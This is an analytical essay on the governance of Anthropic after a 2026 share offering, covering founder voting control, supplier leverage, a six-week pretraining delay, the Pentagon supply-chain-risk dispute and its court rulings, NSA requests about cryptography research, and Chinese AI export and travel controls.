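Shareholders elect the other three directors in the general vote, so the founders can choose all three even if every other shareholder votes against their choices. Investors had one board seat of their own before the offering but have now lost it. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but neither can vote on general matters.

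The founders' power has limits. If most of the founders cannot agree, their special share follows the public's vote, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a new owner to take over the board quickly (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report).

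The founders and the trust could also disagree. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's, describes a check on the trust. One of the trust's four directors has a "designated" seat. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can refuse to approve and let the employees decide.

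In a serious dispute, Anthropic's founders and the trust could each count on choosing three directors. Employees might then decide who filled the seventh seat, and so which side had a majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave before their board gave way, whereas Anthropic's staff have a formal vote, which probably makes a sudden collapse less likely. But the vote also lets people whose pay and savings may depend on the company's growth influence whether the trust has a majority.

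### A patron that can't take its money back

The offering strengthened the founders' legal position just as they took the most money. Emerson's rule helps explain how. Anthropic needed capital badly but could get it from many buyers, so no single buyer could insist on a vote. Shareholders who dislike a later decision can sell their shares to someone else, but they cannot withdraw their money from Anthropic. A low share price would still hurt the company, because its stock would appeal less to staff and future share sales would raise less money.

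Suppliers are in a stronger position than shareholders because Anthropic needs them every day. Zinner reports that their contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it misses the rent. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google is a shareholder, a supplier and a competitor. Zinner adds that having these contractual rights does not mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

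The total size of Anthropic's commitments matters more than any one contract. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the November sales, and Mowshowitz puts the cash it already had at $131 billion, for a total of roughly $248 billion. It owed about $71 billion in the year from the end of September 2026, so it could pay at that rate for more than three years without earning anything. But its longer-term commitments total around $900 billion. Unless it can renegotiate them, customers or new investors will have to provide most of the remaining $650 billion.

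The founders' votes therefore protect them from shareholders who might dismiss them for being cautious. A long fall in sales is a much greater threat, because they still have to pay for the data centres.

### A six-week delay

On November 30, ten days after the offering closed, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the full passage. The company had postponed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would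 wait longer if necessary.

On a favourable reading, founder control exists to allow decisions like this delay. Nobody outside the company ordered it, and shareholders who disliked it could not have stopped it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had understood the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down by itself, so the company did slightly more than he expected.

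On a sceptical reading, the delay may achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods in smaller experiments, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

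The 14-day wait sounds shorter but could do more, because it would apply to each new frontier model and would hold back the AI systems that speed up the research itself. If Anthropic kept the wait in place the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the same group estimates that full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

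Some readers suspected the delay was not a real sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake delay. Outsiders can't yet tell, because they would need to see the original schedule and what the computers were doing in December.

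The two readings can both be true, because a later launch can cost the company a lot even if it benefits everyone else only a little. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If a later launch cost it 5% of six weeks' revenue, a figure invented for illustration, it would lose nearly $400 million. The company would be making a sincere sacrifice, but the world might gain only a few days.

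The delay also fits the view that competition steers AI companies. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team's strength is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. A six-week pause by a company that may be a few months ahead roughly matches that model's prediction. A delay longer than Anthropic's lead, while competitors carried on, would be a stronger test of founder control.

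### Influence or dependence?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for building a successful company because others will copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Competitors can adopt the safety methods a company publishes, and good researchers want to work at a company known for a responsible practice. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Success also pays for safety research on the most advanced models, which is hard to do without access to one.

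He admits a tension in this plan, because a company has more influence over the others when it leads, but taking the lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy works, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead to keep to its mission.

The recruitment story is plausible because researchers are scarce, and it suggests a way for them to use the bargaining power Belfield says they have. But it comes from the person with the most reason to believe it, and it applies best to practices that are cheap to copy. A competitor may publish a risk report to win over a good candidate, but it is less likely to leave its computers idle for six months. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators is a better example. The White House later recommended similar steps for the whole industry, although the Hugging Face break-in had given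 officials a separate reason to do so.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used hypothetical odds to argue that Anthropic should continue developing AI. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, but only a 60% chance when someone else does, then stopping alone looks like a mistake.

This comparison ignores the possibilities that Anthropic may not finish first and that its presence may speed up the race. Suppose it has a one-in-three chance of being first. Its participation then adds a third of 20 percentage points, or about 6.7 points, to the chance that things go well. If it also speeds up the race enough to lower that chance by more than 6.7 points, the world would be safer without it. With a one-in-two chance of being first, the break-even point would be 10 points. Nobody has a reliable estimate of Anthropic's chance of finishing first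 or of the harm from a faster race, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

The worry about speed has some historical support. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because Google had bought DeepMind, and dissatisfied OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Each group wanted a safer company than the last but added another competitor, which usually increases the danger in the race model.

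Critics also argue that success limits the goals a company can pursue. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In his essay, Amodei calls the extreme form of this, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding, dangerous and ill-advised for any company. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic stops short of the extreme. But a company will find it harder to say where to stop once it has told investors that its survival depends on moving in that direction.

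Lifland objects instead that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead over China. A company can't gain that much time by setting an example, however much money it makes, so he wants a pause and an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about how long the safety work will take, influence over other American companies is useful but far from sufficient.

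Apart from the dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic's founders are not publicly known to have refused a patron's demand. Their control has therefore not faced the kind of test that OpenAI's board failed. Halting training for a year would be such a test. The founders have the votes to order a halt, but the company would still have to pay bills averaging nearly $6 billion a month, and customers and researchers could leave for a competitor with a better model.

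## What can governments and armed forces demand of AI companies?

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years to help it adopt AI. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $100 million, the most the contract would pay in an average year, in little more than half a day. Anthropic could afford to refuse such a small customer, and it did in February 2026, but within a week the government had put what Anthropic estimated at billions of dollars of other income at risk. Armed forces no longer pay for most AI research, so their power over it must come from something other than their research budgets.

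### From paying for AI to buying it

Early American AI research depended largely on military money. In 1962 ARPA, the Pentagon agency that had paid for TRG's laser programme, hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run a new office for computing research. A year later it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about $2 million for a project on shared computers, and some of this money supported Marvin Minsky's AI group. ARPA also became the main patron of AI research at Stanford and at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Licklider chose researchers he thought able, gave them large multi-year grants and mostly let them pick their own problems.

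In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Congress softened the rule a year later, but ARPA kept moving towards projects with an obvious use. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975, wanted AI researchers to explain which military problem each project would solve and how he could tell whether it had succeeded. A five-year programme on speech recognition ended in 1976. A Carnegie Mellon system had met ARPA's targets with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, but the agency declined to fund a second programme. The researchers had few other patrons as large as ARPA, so a handful of officials could redirect much of the field.

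The Pentagon now has to persuade the people who build AI to work with it. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023), a lawyer in the US armed forces, points out that companies fund most AI themselves and develop it for civilian uses. He surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, who generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer but were put off by its contract rules and buying procedures.

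In principle the Pentagon could build its own leading models, as the army built K-25, but the sums it has offered AI companies are far too small for that. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received a contract worth up to $200 million. At the typical cost estimated by Epoch AI, the four contracts at their full value would pay for about 18 megawatts of data centre, less than 2% of the capacity of Anthropic's site in Indiana.

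### An ultimatum over two uses

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in one of the lawsuits that followed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms ruled out using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not switch the model off.

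In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for new terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought the word "lawful" gave Americans too little protection from surveillance. Officials can legally buy records of where people go and what they read online, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone.

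On February 24, 2026, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Hegseth said Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national security, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

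Lin later found these threats hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. But resource dependence theory suggests that both could come from the same worry, because a buyer that depends on a supplier it cannot control may try either to gain control or to end the dependence.

Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed formal designations on March 3. A day later Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's case that Anthropic was a "hostile" company, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said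 the two sides were "very close".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the second ruling at length.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 | A broader supply-chain law from 2018 |
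| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Lin set aside the designation and the wider ban | The judges upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The rulings are compatible on the older law, where the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but they conflict on free speech. Lin relied on officials' words, such as Michael's complaint about Anthropic's behaviour "through the press". She also noted the government's later admission that it would have worried about Anthropic altering Claude even if the company had accepted its terms. The appeals majority thought Anthropic's refusal of those terms explained the Pentagon's decision.

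The government's best argument is that the military would keep receiving models shaped by a company that objects to some lawful operations, because Anthropic trains every new version of Claude and the military cannot use an old version for ever. This argument does not depend on the claim that Claude has a hidden off switch, from which the government largely retreated in Lin's court. The appeals majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not its motives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that armed forces face real uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Voters can also remove the president who commands those forces, but they cannot remove Anthropic's founders.

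This is a good reason to buy from another company but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk, because nobody can fully predict any company's models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models of this kind, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it.

Anthropic's best argument is that it stated its limits openly and offered to leave, whereas a saboteur would have signed the contract and cheated. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, thought the 2018 law covered intentional deception, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on a product. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision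 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision creates uncertainty for other contractors.

The warning also matters for experts' influence. The Pentagon most needs to hear from the engineer who knows that a model is unsafe for some military task. If her company can lose other customers for raising the problem publicly, the company has a reason to keep her quiet.

The government seems right that it may choose its suppliers, and neither Anthropic nor Lin disputed this. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business is much harder to defend. He used the government's power over other companies to punish a refusal to sell, and Lin found that he had no legal authority for the ban.

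On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

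Meanwhile, both rulings stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run, but it cannot forbid contractors to use Claude for unrelated work. Some contractors may stop using it anyway. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports lawyers' advice that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

### What the rivals accepted

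Hegseth could threaten Anthropic more easily because its competitors were willing to sell. Hours after he cut the company off, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required that humans remain responsible for the use of force. He added that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy.

That last point may explain why OpenAI got a deal and Anthropic did not. A limit that repeats existing law places no new restriction on the Pentagon, and it may weaken if the law changes or officials reinterpret it. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold whatever the law allowed. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, having just lost the customer to OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard a few days earlier.

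Google had moved in the same direction a year earlier. After the protest over Project Maven in 2018, it had promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had obtained a ban on military use when he sold DeepMind to Google, signed the announcement with a colleague. They cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. No outsider could enforce the 2018 promises, so Google could drop them without anyone else's consent.

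Some researchers disagreed with their employers. In March 2026, OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in support of Anthropic, according to the docket published by Clearinghouse. The brief may have helped Anthropic in court, but it did not change what their own companies sold to the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal therefore limited the military's use of Claude but probably had little effect on what it could do with AI overall.

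### When the military patron wants less research

The government wanted fewer restrictions on AI in the Pentagon dispute, but it has twice asked for more restrictions on cryptography, the science of codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, had little competition from universities until the 1970s. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first exchanging a key, and a team at MIT found a practical method to do this.

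In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineers' association that published much of this work. He warned that discussing it at international meetings might break arms export laws. The NSA said he had acted on his own. On the advice of a Stanford lawyer, Hellman presented his students' papers himself at a conference that October, because a prosecution would have been harder for the students to cope with than for him.

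The NSA also tried to influence the researchers' funding. Its officials told the National Science Foundation that only the NSA could fund cryptography, but the foundation's lawyers found no law to support this. In 1980 the foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the MIT team, that it would not pay for part of his research because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his results and refused its money. After the dispute became public, the foundation agreed to pay.

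Secrecy orders were a stronger tool, because an inventor who ignores one can go to prison. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for coding devices, one from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. After protests, it withdrew both orders within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for talks, and in 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could suggest changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

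The NSA had to settle for so little because cryptographers needed nothing that only the agency could supply. They could work with pencil, paper and an ordinary university computer, and the civilian foundation was willing to pay them.

By 2026 the relevant research needed far more expensive tools. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break codes. They had not broken the codes, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly for fear that China might steal the work.

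According to a *New York Times* account based on unnamed sources, and summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA asked the two companies to pause this research. It also wanted any further research limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to the same account. On December 8, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed having asked for a pause. VandeHei did not know whether all the companies had complied.

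Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause. They supported the government's call for a faster move to newer codes without these weaknesses, and said they would both finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

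The companies also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. That week she published an article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, arguing for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Americans stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses and tell no one.

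Whether she is right depends on how much earlier a discovery warns defenders and how much it helps a thief. Suppose a hostile state would find a weakness by itself in four years, while everyone else would take seven years to replace the affected codes. It could then read secrets for three years. If an American company finds the weakness first, its warning might cut the replacement time to three years. Even if spies steal the method and the hostile state has it in two years, it can then read secrets for one year instead of three. But if the warning only cuts the replacement time to six years, the hostile state can read secrets for four years, and the discovery has made matters worse.

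This reasoning supports the first discovery better than later ones. Once governments have given the warning, further research on breaking the old codes adds little urgency but gives a thief more to steal. But researchers still need to attack the new codes, because repeated failed attacks are the main reason to trust them. A pause limited to research on breaking the old codes would be easier to defend than a pause in all cryptography research.

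The NSA's motives are also open to doubt, because the agency breaks codes and could benefit if a weakness were known only to its partners. But it publicly urged everyone to replace the old codes, which would be strange if it mainly wanted to exploit them.

### Funding, permits and passports in China

The Chinese government pays for AI more directly, although private companies there also build leading models. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Since August 2023, the government has also required companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

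In October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, which makes it milder in this respect than Meyer's letter, which treated publication itself as a possible export. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

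The Chinese government has also tried to limit researchers' travel. In February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials worried that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. The advice was not a formal ban, and nobody has published a count of the people affected.

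By Emerson's rule, travel limits increase a government's power over a researcher even if it pays her nothing. A scientist with job offers in Beijing and California can play one employer against the other, as Galileo did with Venice and Florence. If she cannot safely travel, all her possible employers answer to the same government. She may still have several offers, because Chinese companies compete hard for staff, but she would be under that government's rules at any of them.

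### Leverage without a research budget

A government can therefore have leverage over a company it does not fund if it can cut off something else the company needs, such as customers, permits or staff. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the February ban. Anthropic told Lin's court that it would lose at least half its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers if the measures stood. A cloud supplier could also seriously harm Anthropic, but it would normally have to break a contract first, whereas a government can change the rules.

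Courts can reduce the leverage that governments have over AI companies. Lin suspended the measures in her case within a month, and Anthropic later held the largest share sale on record. A Chinese company could hardly expect a court to give it the same help against the Chinese government.

Governments also depend on the companies. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was defending its ban, the NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. The Defense Production Act might have forced Anthropic to hand over a finished model, but the next one would depend on researchers who could resign. If all four of the Pentagon's AI suppliers had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had no comparable supplier to turn to, but companies that compete for the same contracts find it difficult to agree on such limits.

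The US government may have more influence over the release of models than its public rules give it. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name the models or the legal authority for this. The companies may comply because they share the NSA's fears, or because they saw what happened to Anthropic in February. As long as the reviews stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is holding models back because they are dangerous or merely because they are inconvenient.
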